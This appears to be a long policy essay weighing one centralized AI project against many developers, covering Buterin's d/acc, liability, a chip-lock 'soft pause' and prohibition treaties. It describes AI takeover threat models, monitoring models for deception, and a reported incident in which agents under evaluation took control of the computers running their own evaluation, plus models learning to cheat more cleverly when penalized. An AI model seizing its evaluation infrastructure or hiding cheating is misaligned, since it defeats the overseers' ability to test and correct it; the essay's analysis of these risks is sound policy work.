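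In this model, the risk depends on the number of developers, although the danger comes from the systems they build. A single project that built five generations of AI, each with a 2 percent chance of being fatal, would also face a total risk of 9.6 percent. But it could inspect each system, use the safe ones for alignment research, and stop building until that research had made the next one less dangerous. Five competitors might all want to do this, but none could count on the other four to wait.

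However, developers could agree to wait without merging. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, says that agreement among fewer than ten people would probably be enough to slow AI down. They include the heads of the laboratories and the leaders of a couple of countries. Such an agreement can still be extremely hard to reach, but it would reduce the number of dangerous attempts without putting one of these people in charge of the only laboratory.

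### Shared flaws, racing and coups

Developers' risks are probably correlated, because developers hire from the same small group of researchers, read the same papers and train their models in similar ways. If a training method has a fatal flaw, everyone who uses it may fail together. In the extreme case, where all the danger comes from a shared flaw, five developers are no more likely to cause extinction than one.

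A more moderate assumption is that about half of each developer's 2 percent risk comes from a flaw they all share. The total risk is then 5.9 percent with five developers and 19 percent with twenty, well below the earlier figures. The highest chance of tyranny at which a single project is still worth choosing also falls, to about 4 percent against five developers and 18 percent against twenty.

Shared flaws weaken the case for centralizing, but they also weaken the hope that a good AI would stop a bad one. That would require AIs to fail at different times and in different ways. If they do, the other developers may be able to contain a failure. For five developers to be as safe as one in the original model, about four out of every five failures would have to be stopped, and for twenty developers, 19 out of 20. This assumes that nobody could stop a failure at a single project, which is plausible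 if nobody outside it has comparable AI.

Competition can also change each developer's risk. If it makes five developers careless enough to double their individual risk from 2 to 4 percent, the total risk rises from 9.6 to 18.5 percent. If customers and regulators instead push each developer to halve its risk to 1 percent, the total falls to 4.9 percent. That is still more than double the risk from a single project that stays at 2 percent, but a single project might become careless too. In its analysis of a single Western project, Forethought left open whether competition lowers safety standards more than it raises them.

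More developers also give thieves more targets. Suppose spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing a single project's model, but only a 33 percent chance against each of three companies because they must divide their efforts. If the attempts are independent, the spies have a 70 percent chance of stealing at least one of the three companies' models. Whoever runs the stolen copy becomes another developer, and probably a less careful one.

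The assumption that tyranny can arise only under a single project understates the risk of competition. The commander of a fully automated army, an example from *Liberty by Design*, could attempt a coup even in a world with many AI projects. If a world with five developers has a 5 percent chance of ending in tyranny, a single project is worse only if its own chance of tyranny exceeds 12.4 percent, up from 7.8 percent under the original assumption.

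Shared flaws favour having several developers, theft favours having one, and racing could favour either, so none of these corrections settles the question. The answer depends most on how likely an individual developer is to cause a disaster nobody else can stop.

### Only one try

People could deal with smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer because these problems built up over years, which left time to notice and respond. A superintelligence that escaped control might leave no time for a second attempt.

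The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligence, divides AI development into a "Before", when AIs can't yet take over, and an "After", when they can. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* discusses this division in a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. Developers can correct their mistakes in the Before, but in the After their methods have to work the first time, on an AI that may behave differently because it now has a chance of taking over.

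The history of nuclear testing shows why careful preparation may not be enough. According to Bostrom, the physicist Edward Teller worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to release the energy of six million tonnes of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed one form of lithium would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists could learn from that error, but one of similar size in the earlier calculation would have killed everyone.

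The objection is strongest if AI goes suddenly from harmless to unstoppable. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* argues that a single AI about as clever as a person, running at normal speed, could no more take over the world than an ordinary person could, so researchers can safely study and experiment on it. But a company would not run just one, and millions of fast copies working together could do things that no single copy could. Tests on one copy might not reveal how the group would behave.

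There have already been some warning signs from AI. Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the American government's main AI agency, discussed the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in a series of three public lectures in late 2026, which he and Wiblin published together. In that attack, agents that OpenAI was testing ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thought the attack unfolded almost as an attempt to take over the world would, with the main differences being that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and didn't aim for complete control.

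This is evidence against the simplest version of the "only one try" objection, because people survived the attack and can study it. But they have to learn the right lesson from it. Christiano says that developers who penalize their models for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. A laboratory could therefore respond to every warning and still end up with an AI that misbehaves undetected.

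There may also be too little time to respond. Bostrom notes that an international agreement might come too late if the danger becomes obvious only after safeguards are needed, and he uses this to argue for building strong institutions early. Buterin could use the same reasoning to argue for building defences early, since air filters and secure software also take years to install.

More developers can help people learn while failures are survivable, because they try different methods and notice different problems. One that finds a good safety technique can show the others that it works, whereas a single project might overlook the technique or have leaders who don't want to hear about the problem it addresses. But the technique helps everyone only if its inventor shares it, and companies often treat valuable methods as trade secrets. Once any failure could be fatal, additional experiments become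 much less attractive. This makes a reasonable case for having many developers now and far fewer, or none, working on superintelligence.

People also disagree about how much extra intelligence would help an AI that escaped. If the benefits diminish quickly, governments could fight it with older, trustworthy AIs, as long as they still had most of the computers and weapons. If the benefits don't diminish, even a large number of weaker AIs might lose. The attacker also has an advantage because human bodies are fragile and people can't be restored from backups, so it has to succeed only once.

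### Buterin's doubts about polytheistic AI

The usual alternative to a single project is a world of many comparably strong AIs and developers that hold each other in check, which Buterin calls polytheistic AI. He finds the idea interesting but doubts it would be stable.

His doubts come partly from his work on Ethereum. Thousands of computers keep the blockchain's shared records, and their owners can choose among several programs for the job. If more than two-thirds of the network ran the same program, a bug in it could make the network accept false records as final. Ethereum's supporters therefore try to keep any one program from dominating. They reduced the share of the most popular, Prysm, from over 70 percent to under 45 percent, but Buterin stresses that this would not have happened without deliberate effort.

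The example can support either side. It shows that a community can undo a concentration of power without ordering anyone to change, which is encouraging for d/acc. But Ethereum's users had a common interest in spreading out, and the programs did similar jobs. An AI company wants to be the largest, and its customers have good reason to choose the best model even if that makes the company more dominant. Prysm also couldn't use its popularity to improve itself, as the leading AI might. Buterin fears that once AIs are more powerful than humans, nothing could restore the balance.

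Human checks and balances may also be a poor guide to how AIs would restrain one another. An ambitious politician is one person who needs allies, and recruiting them gives rivals a chance to notice. An AI can instead copy itself, share memories between the copies and operate many machines. The other AIs would have to detect every serious attempt to gain power this way, including attempts by copies of themselves.

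Buterin fears that people might become the pets of superintelligent AIs, and this could happen even if there were a stable balance among those AIs. An arrangement that protects AI developers from one another doesn't necessarily keep people in charge.

### Naam's case for many AIs

Ramez Naam is more optimistic about a world of many AIs. In his 2026 case for what he calls plural AI, he argues that broad access gives people the tools to protect themselves, while a single controller would leave everyone exposed to its mistakes. If one model has a blind spot or refuses to help with an urgent problem, people can use another.

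Naam classes AI with information technologies such as the printing press and the mobile phone, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI declared that the presses had to be controlled because printing could spread serious evils as well as useful books. Naam thinks the pope was right to be afraid, but only for the Church. Martin Luther later used printing to spread his criticisms across Germany and break the Church's monopoly.

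That history is a good reason to be suspicious when powerful people say that ordinary people can't be trusted with a technology. It is much less helpful for thinking about misalignment, because a printing press has no goals and can't copy itself or hide what it's doing from the printer.

Computer security is a better test of the argument. Naam expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, but thinks intrusions will get worse first because attackers adapt faster. He observes that many attackers now get past the safeguards on closed commercial models, so keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent misuse. But it lets the company improve the safeguards or close an attacker's account, which nobody can do once the attacker has a copy of the model.

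To deal with dangerous AIs, Naam would like developers to use one another's models to check their own. This could catch mistakes that a company's own model misses. But a comment on *The IABIED statement is not literally true* warns that identical minds share blind spots and biases, and models from different companies may share them too if they learn from similar data. Developers would have to measure how often one model catches another's deception before relying on this method.

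Naam, in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, places the burden of proof on those who want a single AI. He says the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. This is persuasive about ordinary tyranny, but history offers no example of a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship, so the worst outcome on his side of the argument is also hypothetical. A reader of the essay objected that diversity isn't always good, giving the example of a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

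Naam is willing to reconsider if an AI model by itself could threaten extinction, which is consistent with the urn model. If the risk is 0.2 percent per developer, a single project with even a 1 percent chance of becoming tyrannical would be worse than five projects.

Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50 percent if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, a belief that would change Naam's mind. Christiano hopes people will do better, and he says any such number is subjective. If five developers with equal, independent risks created a combined 50 percent risk, each would have about a 13 percent chance of causing a takeover. A single project with that 13 percent risk would then be preferable unless its chance of becoming tyrannical exceeded 43 percent. But if the danger came mostly from training methods that all the developers used, merging them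 into one project would barely reduce it, and slowing them all down would be better. Christiano's proposals include transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and probably slowing down now.

### Is the leader pulling away?

A balance among AI developers requires the others to keep up with the leader. One way to measure whether they do is to compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into an index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a gap of three months and 7 points. The leaders may have moved slightly further ahead, but the change is too small to show that they are leaving the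 others behind.

The gap is larger for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched what closed models could do six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

Public tests probably make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's figure, the gap would be about eight months. But some private tests rely on outside companies to run the open models, and those companies may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

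Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. It predicts that open models will stay close to closed ones in coding, where public code provides plenty of training data and computers can easily check whether an answer works.

A gap of four to eight months supports Naam's argument that AI is not becoming a monopoly, but it is less reassuring about Bostrom's urn. If a leading company builds a model that can help someone cause a catastrophe, people worldwide might be able to download something similar within a year. Defenders would have that long to prepare, which may be enough to fix important software but not to protect every hospital and power station.

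The lead has also changed several times among closed models. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for most of the year after its release. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024, OpenAI soon regained the lead, and an experimental version of Google's Gemini led for a time that August. Google led again with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. A large early lead therefore didn't become permanent. But the votes measure which answers people prefer, and a company could fall behind in popularity while moving ahead in AI research.

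This turnover happened when humans still did most of that research. Christiano expects progress to become much faster within a year or two as AI takes over more of the work. The same lead in months would then mean a larger gap in ability. If research became four times as fast, a four-month lead would be worth 16 months of progress at the old pace. Followers also learn by studying and imitating leaders' released models, so a company that kept its best AI for its own research would be harder to catch. The public rankings would not show the gap, because they include only models that outsiders can use.

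## What does d/acc propose instead, and does it need a centre of its own?

If AI research speeds up as much as Christiano expects, superintelligence might arrive before d/acc's defences are ready, because air filters, secure software and fast vaccines take years to develop and deploy.

### Are defences too slow?

Buterin thought the most compelling objection to his first essay came from AI safety researchers. They agreed that the defences would be worth building if strong AI were half a century away, but they expected superintelligence within about six years and wanted governments to slow the dangerous work as well, even if that upset powerful people. Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered no specific way to slow it. In January 2025 he asked himself what regulation he would support in "the least convenient world", where AI is very risky and may be only five years away.

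The criticism has become stronger since then. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that a swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives Congress "maybe a year" to act. If they are right, there is not enough time even to refit hospitals with better ventilation.

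Buterin is less certain about the dates. In November 2026 he described one group of people who expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution, and another who think superintelligence could be powerful enough to destroy the world in less than three years. He claimed only medium confidence in his own views. Building defences makes sense whichever group is right, and so does liability, one of his two proposals. The other, a worldwide cut in computing power, is only for an emergency, and only the second group's forecast would make it necessary.

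### Who should pay when AI does harm?

Liability lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible. Buterin likes it because courts can apply the same principle to any technology, whereas a rule based on training costs soon goes out of date. He considers four groups that might have to pay.

| Who would pay | What they control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How they use the AI | Some are anonymous or could never pay for a catastrophe |
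| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | Access to the model and checks on its use | There may be no deployer if people run an open-weight model themselves |
| Developers | Training and built-in safeguards | They can't foresee every use, and others can retrain an open-weight model |
| Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks | How secure the equipment is | They may be victims with no influence over the AI |

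Buterin thinks holding users liable creates the best incentives. Someone who has to pay for the harm an AI causes will want one that follows instructions, which pushes developers towards "mecha suits for the human mind" and away from AIs that act on their own. User liability also gives companies less reason to keep models secret, demand identity documents or shut out whole regions. He grants that some users could not pay, but says the average AI company's customer could, so developers would still need to reassure customers that their products were safe.

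He would also accept liability for deployers and developers, so that someone with money has a reason to be careful. He describes this as a tax on control. A developer could give up control of a model by publishing it, or keep control and use, say, 20 percent of it for purposes set by law.

His most original suggestion is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give companies, hospitals and laboratories everywhere a strong reason to secure their computers and biological equipment. But the rule could be harsh. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had then used its computers to cause a disaster, Hugging Face might have had to pay for damage done by another company's AI. A fairer version would excuse owners who met a reasonable security standard, though somebody would have to set that standard.

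Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because no company can pay for them. If a company worth $100 billion takes a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million, and liability gives it one-hundredth of the incentive it should have. Nobody could sue after an extinction, either. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe, and that governments require developers to buy insurance. Both measures would make companies pay for dangerous behaviour before the worst happened.

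Existing law makes AI companies liable for only some of the harm they might cause. A revised EU directive, due to take effect in national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers of defective software, including AI, liable for certain injuries and losses even if they weren't careless. It was written for ordinary accidents and won't make a company bear the cost of a possible pandemic.

Liability also doesn't cover militaries, as Buterin admits. The US government, for example, is immune from claims over its forces' combat activities in wartime. An army that lost control of an AI might never have to answer for it in court.

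### A chip that needs weekly permission

The soft pause is meant to reach armies as well as companies. Buterin wants the world to be able to cut available AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years, if AI close to superintelligence begins to do things that risk a catastrophe. Governments could start by making owners register their AI hardware and prove where it is. A more advanced version would add a small security chip to every new piece of industrial AI hardware. It would work roughly as follows:

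1. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each hold a secret digital key. The security chip stores the matching public keys, which can check a signature but not create one.
2. Every week, each body uses its secret key to sign a message allowing AI hardware to run for that week.
3. The hardware's owner downloads the three signatures. If the security chip finds all three valid, the hardware keeps running. If one is missing, it stops.

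The message specifies the week but not the device, so the same signatures work on every machine in the world. The three bodies could not allow an American data centre to run while switching off a Chinese one, because the Chinese operators could copy the American signatures. A legal order to shut down would be much easier to apply selectively, since a government can exempt its own army.

The bodies might still cheat by publicly refusing to sign and then secretly giving their signatures to one army. Buterin suggests that the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them. This would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

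Laptops and phones would not have the lock, and Buterin thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending it to them. Leaving them out seems safe for now. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread across many places has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Training one frontier model on consumer devices would take perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

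### Who would make the locks, and who would sign?

Only a few companies would have to cooperate to put locks in new chips. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, points out in the magazine Persuasion that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips and that Nvidia designs most of them. A secret factory is unlikely because it would need machines from ASML, which everyone would be watching. China could be a bigger problem if it developed good enough chipmaking and openly refused to fit the locks. The other countries would then have to pressure it, and they could not safely switch off their own hardware while China's was running.

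The lock is also only as trustworthy as the companies that make it. A government could order a manufacturer to leave a hidden way around it. Random inspections would catch a missing lock, but a deliberate flaw inside a chip is much harder to find. Armies could also keep chips on guarded bases and spend months trying to disable the locks. The design would therefore probably hold back companies better than it would hold back the militaries Buterin fears most.

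Hardware already in use would delay the soft pause because it has no locks. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, every new chip had a lock and no old chips wore out, unlocked chips would take 3.3 years to fall to 10 percent of total computing power and 6.6 years to fall to 1 percent. If computing power tripled every year, the times would be 2.1 and 4.2 years. Engineers would also need time to design the locks first. The soft pause may therefore take too long to prepare if timelines are short, which is the problem it is supposed to solve.

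Registering old chips would help. Plan A estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, which is enough for a cut of nearly 99 percent. Inspectors could then turn off old data centres by hand while locks stopped the new ones, but governments could exempt their armies from the manual shutdown.

Buterin doesn't say which three bodies should sign. The World Health Organization has no army, but it is his main example of a central body that made a terrible mistake. The UN Security Council gives a veto to five countries with nuclear weapons. A new organization could have a better design, but states would have to agree on who runs it.

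Requiring all three signatures lets any one body stop AI by refusing to sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bodies act independently and each has a 1 percent chance per year of wrongly refusing. The chance of an unnecessary shutdown is then about 3 percent a year. If each body also has a 10 percent chance of giving in to pressure to sign during a real emergency, all three give in only one time in 1,000. If any two signatures were enough, the yearly chance of an unnecessary shutdown would fall to 0.03 percent, but the chance of failing to stop AI in an emergency would rise to 2.8 percent. Buterin's rule makes sense if a missed emergency is far worse than an unnecessary shutdown, which might no longer be true once hospitals and power grids depend on AI every day.

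### How much time would a pause gain?

A pause cuts the number of chips available, but researchers can keep finding ways to do more with each chip. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given standard had been halving about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold improvement in efficiency each year. AI now does much more of the research, so the improvement could be sixfold a year.

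Algorithms that improve by a factor of *g* each year make up for a *c*-fold cut in computing power after ln(*c*)/ln(*g*) years.

| Cut in computing power | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold (90%) | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Hundredfold (99%) | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

This is a simplification because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the cut halved the speed of algorithmic progress, every time in the table would double. Some improvements also work only on very large models, which nobody could train during the pause. So the figures are probably low, unless researchers already have many untested ideas that need few chips.

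A 99 percent cut in computing power looks much safer than a 90 percent cut. If progress multiplied effective computing power by six each year, developers under a 90 percent cut would be back at their starting level before a two-year pause ended. Under a 99 percent cut, they would still have only 36 percent of that level at the end of the pause.

The end of the pause could be more dangerous than the pause. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year during a two-year pause that cuts computing power by 99 percent. Developers would finish with 9 percent of their original effective computing power, and when the bodies signed again, it would jump to 900 percent within a week. The bodies could restart more gently by signing for only one week in ten, then one in five, and so on. But the pause would still have to produce something that made the more powerful AI safer.

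Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Covid vaccines are encouraging evidence that emergencies speed up development, since companies developed them in under a year instead of the more typical ten. But that is a tenfold speedup, far short of a hundredfold, and it built on decades of earlier research. Nobody knows whether alignment research would speed up in the same way.

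The pause would also leave defenders with only 1 to 10 percent of the usual AI computing power for finding software flaws and designing vaccines. Open-weight models running on ordinary computers would become much more useful, which gives d/acc supporters one reason to oppose Plan A's ban on new ones, although attackers could use them too.

### Delay for everyone

Others want a treaty that imposes a longer delay. Miotti, who helped propose MAGIC in 2023, argued in Persuasion in 2026 for an international prohibition on superintelligence instead. Each member country would ban its development at home, and together they would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any country that tried to build it. Satellites could find the data centres, which need as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists has already used free satellite images to follow one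 being built in the United Arab Emirates.

A prohibition answers much of Buterin's objection to MAGIC, because nobody would own the forbidden technology. Miotti thinks every country has an interest in such a ban, since an uncontrollable AI could overpower any government. But a government that believes it can control superintelligence won't agree, and those are the governments the treaty most needs to stop. His comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it sounds, because nine countries have them, and deterrence is probably a large part of why none has been used in war since 1945.

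People who seldom agree support the idea. In autumn 2025 Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both called for a prohibition. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned that superintelligence could cause extinction and want binding limits. Common Dreams quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. International agreement is further away. According to *Il freno d’emergenza dell’Ia*, an opinion article in Il Giornale, Trump rejected global rules at a summit in Shenzhen, though he was later open to "common guardrails" with China.

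The length of a halt matters a great deal to d/acc. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, hopes for a pause of decades, during which people solve alignment, make themselves more intelligent or "fortify" the pause so that it can last indefinitely. Miotti himself expects better algorithms and smaller chips to make monitoring much harder, perhaps within a few years. A permanent ban would therefore need increasingly intrusive inspections as the necessary hardware became cheaper.

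Buterin accepts a pause partly because he expects it to end. But his estimate of five years for a supercomputer's work to fit on a laptop looks too short for training the most expensive models. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the fall in the price of a given amount of chip performance at about 30 percent a year. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, training costs fall about 1,400-fold in five years, so a $10 billion model would still cost about $7 million. With sixfold improvement, it would cost about $220,000. That is far beyond a laptop but within reach of a small company or a criminal gang, so his main point that a pause would end still holds.

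OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends a milder approach, limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve, and developers would need to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. These thresholds would slow every leading developer together, but perplexity may be a poor guide to what a model can do after further training or with more time to think. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but nobody outside the company can enforce that promise.

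Governments can prepare without deciding now whether to stop. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to develop ways for countries that distrust each other to check each other's AI work, and technologies that help society withstand AI-driven disruption. They also want to avoid a new regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. This all fits d/acc, but they would widen the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power, whereas Buterin wants limits that apply to everyone equally.

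### What would the defences do?

A pause is useful to d/acc only if people use it to build defences. To decide which defences to build, Buterin asks how an AI might take over the world. It could hack computers, release an engineered plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, so he proposes cyber, biological and information defence. Christiano also lists drones, robots and new weapons among an AI's possible advantages. Buterin's three defences do much less about those, and an AI that controlled an army's robots could take over without releasing a plague.

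Computer security needs improvement most urgently. Miotti, in *Persuasion*, quotes the head of the National Security Agency saying that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. Buterin hopes to improve security with tools such as sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. Such proofs have usually taken too much work for most software, but AI may change that. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude to shorten a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. An AI that can do this may soon be able to verify operating systems. However, a proof does not cover dangers that the specification leaves out, such as an employee who gives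 away a password.

AI may also weaken the mathematics that defenders rely on. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that unreleased Claude models found a faster way for a quantum computer to attack problems behind two new encryption and signature standards. The method helps only with keys far larger than anyone uses, so it isn't a practical threat yet. Buterin called the results "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious" and wants backup methods. His soft pause could have the same problem, since anyone who could forge its three signatures could keep every chip running. Hash-based signatures would be a sensible choice because they rely on different mathematics, and their large size and slowness hardly matter if a chip needs only three a week.

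For biological defence, Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air, most people rely on good ventilation, and about 60 percent wear masks when the devices sound an alarm and stay at home if they test positive. The measures succeed because their effects multiply. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others. Air filtering that halves transmission reduces this to two. If 60 percent of people then don't pass the virus on, it falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure alone would bring the number below one. If the virus were as contagious as measles, which infects at least 12 people per case, the same measures would still leave each person infecting at least 2.4 others. An AI designing a plague could aim for something that contagious.

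Some biological defences need a central rule. Mowshowitz notes that by November 2026 the United States had a national policy for nucleic acid screening, which means checking synthetic DNA and RNA orders for dangerous sequences. Voluntary screening is weaker because a terrorist can buy from a company that doesn't check. Requiring screening is still very different from deciding who may do biology.

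Information defence is the least developed of the three. Besides Community Notes, Buterin likes prediction markets, where betting on what will happen gives people a reason to be accurate. He also mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising. These tools can correct a false claim, but they would do less against an AI that spent months becoming someone's trusted friend.

Paying for all this without a central planner is difficult, because most defences benefit people who don't pay for them. Buterin has promoted quadratic funding, which favours projects with many donors over those with one rich donor. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, with a matching fund paying the extra $9,900, whereas a single $100 donation gets no match. Buterin acknowledges the criticism that this becomes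 a popularity contest and neglects unglamorous work that other projects depend on. His newer method, deep funding, has human jurors compare pairs of projects and uses competing AIs to extend their judgments to thousands more. These methods can direct money fairly, but somebody still has to supply it, and for vaccines only governments have done so on the necessary scale.

### The transparent sandbox

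In November 2026 Buterin also suggested a way to share control of a powerful AI if somebody builds one. According to EconoTimes, his "transparent sandbox" would physically split a model's weights across jurisdictions, so that no single organization could easily control all of them. That could avoid the weakness in MacAskill's split key, which leaves the whole model exposed wherever it runs.

One way to build it would be to put different layers of the model in different countries. Each site would do its part of the calculation and send the result to the next, so any country could stop the model by refusing to pass results on. If there were three sites, each 6,000 kilometres from the other two, signals would take about 90 milliseconds to go round all three for each word or part of a word. A chain of reasoning 100,000 words long would therefore take at least two and a half hours. The system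 could handle many questions at once but would answer each one slowly, which may make it easier to supervise.

Training would be harder to divide because it moves much more data between chips. If one company trained the model and then split it, it could keep a copy, so the countries would need to monitor the training from the start, as they would in an international laboratory. If they also made the shared model the only one of its kind, the result would closely resemble MAGIC, but with a better safeguard against a member leaving.

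### Is a shared power to stop AI a monopoly?

A critic could call d/acc inconsistent, because Buterin warns against giving any institution control of AI but also proposes three institutions that could switch off nearly all of the world's industrial AI.

Defenders of the soft pause would reply that a power to stop is different in kind from a monopoly on building. Withholding permission, like Plan A's limits, gives nobody a new weapon or a secret police force. The three bodies also can't reward friends or punish critics, because their signatures work for everyone or for no one. National shutdown powers don't have this protection. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the emergency shutdown authority in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. An under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would enforce the law, and could shut down one company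 and spare its rivals.

Ordinary industries already operate under similar controls. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's rules to American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Doctors find the paperwork maddening, but a month's supply of the sedative Xanax costs about $14, and the rules don't affect most people's lives. Chip factories are fewer and easier to inspect.

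Opponents answer that the power to stop AI can be used to control governments. In an economy that depends on AI, one of the three bodies could threaten to withhold its signature until governments met its demands, and the threat would be more frightening because it affected everybody. By contrast, no office can close every pharmacy in the world by failing to send a message. Somebody would also have to force reluctant countries to install the locks. Sanctions might be enough against a small country but not against China, so the scheme would rest on agreement among a few great powers.

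A pause could even create the kind of monopoly it is meant to prevent. Suppose it shut down 99 percent of the world's computing power. If one army controlled half of what was left, perhaps because it had disabled the locks on its chips, its share would rise from 0.5 percent to 50 percent without it gaining any chips.

D/acc needs a centre for the soft pause, though a much weaker one than a national project or an international laboratory. This is consistent with Buterin's position, because he objects mainly to institutions that could use AI to dominate everyone else. His three bodies could not do that as long as they had no frontier AI of their own and could not switch chips off selectively. Both conditions would need protection from governments that later wanted to add exceptions. Selective shutdown would give the signatories the same power to favour some users that he fears in a licensing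 agency.

The power to impose a pause should also expire. Buterin limits a pause to one or two years, but the locks would remain in the chips, and people would be tempted to use them again. Manufacturers could design each lock to stop checking signatures after, say, eight years. Governments would then have to decide again whether to put locks in the next generation of chips, and the three bodies would lose their power unless they could show that the world still needed it.
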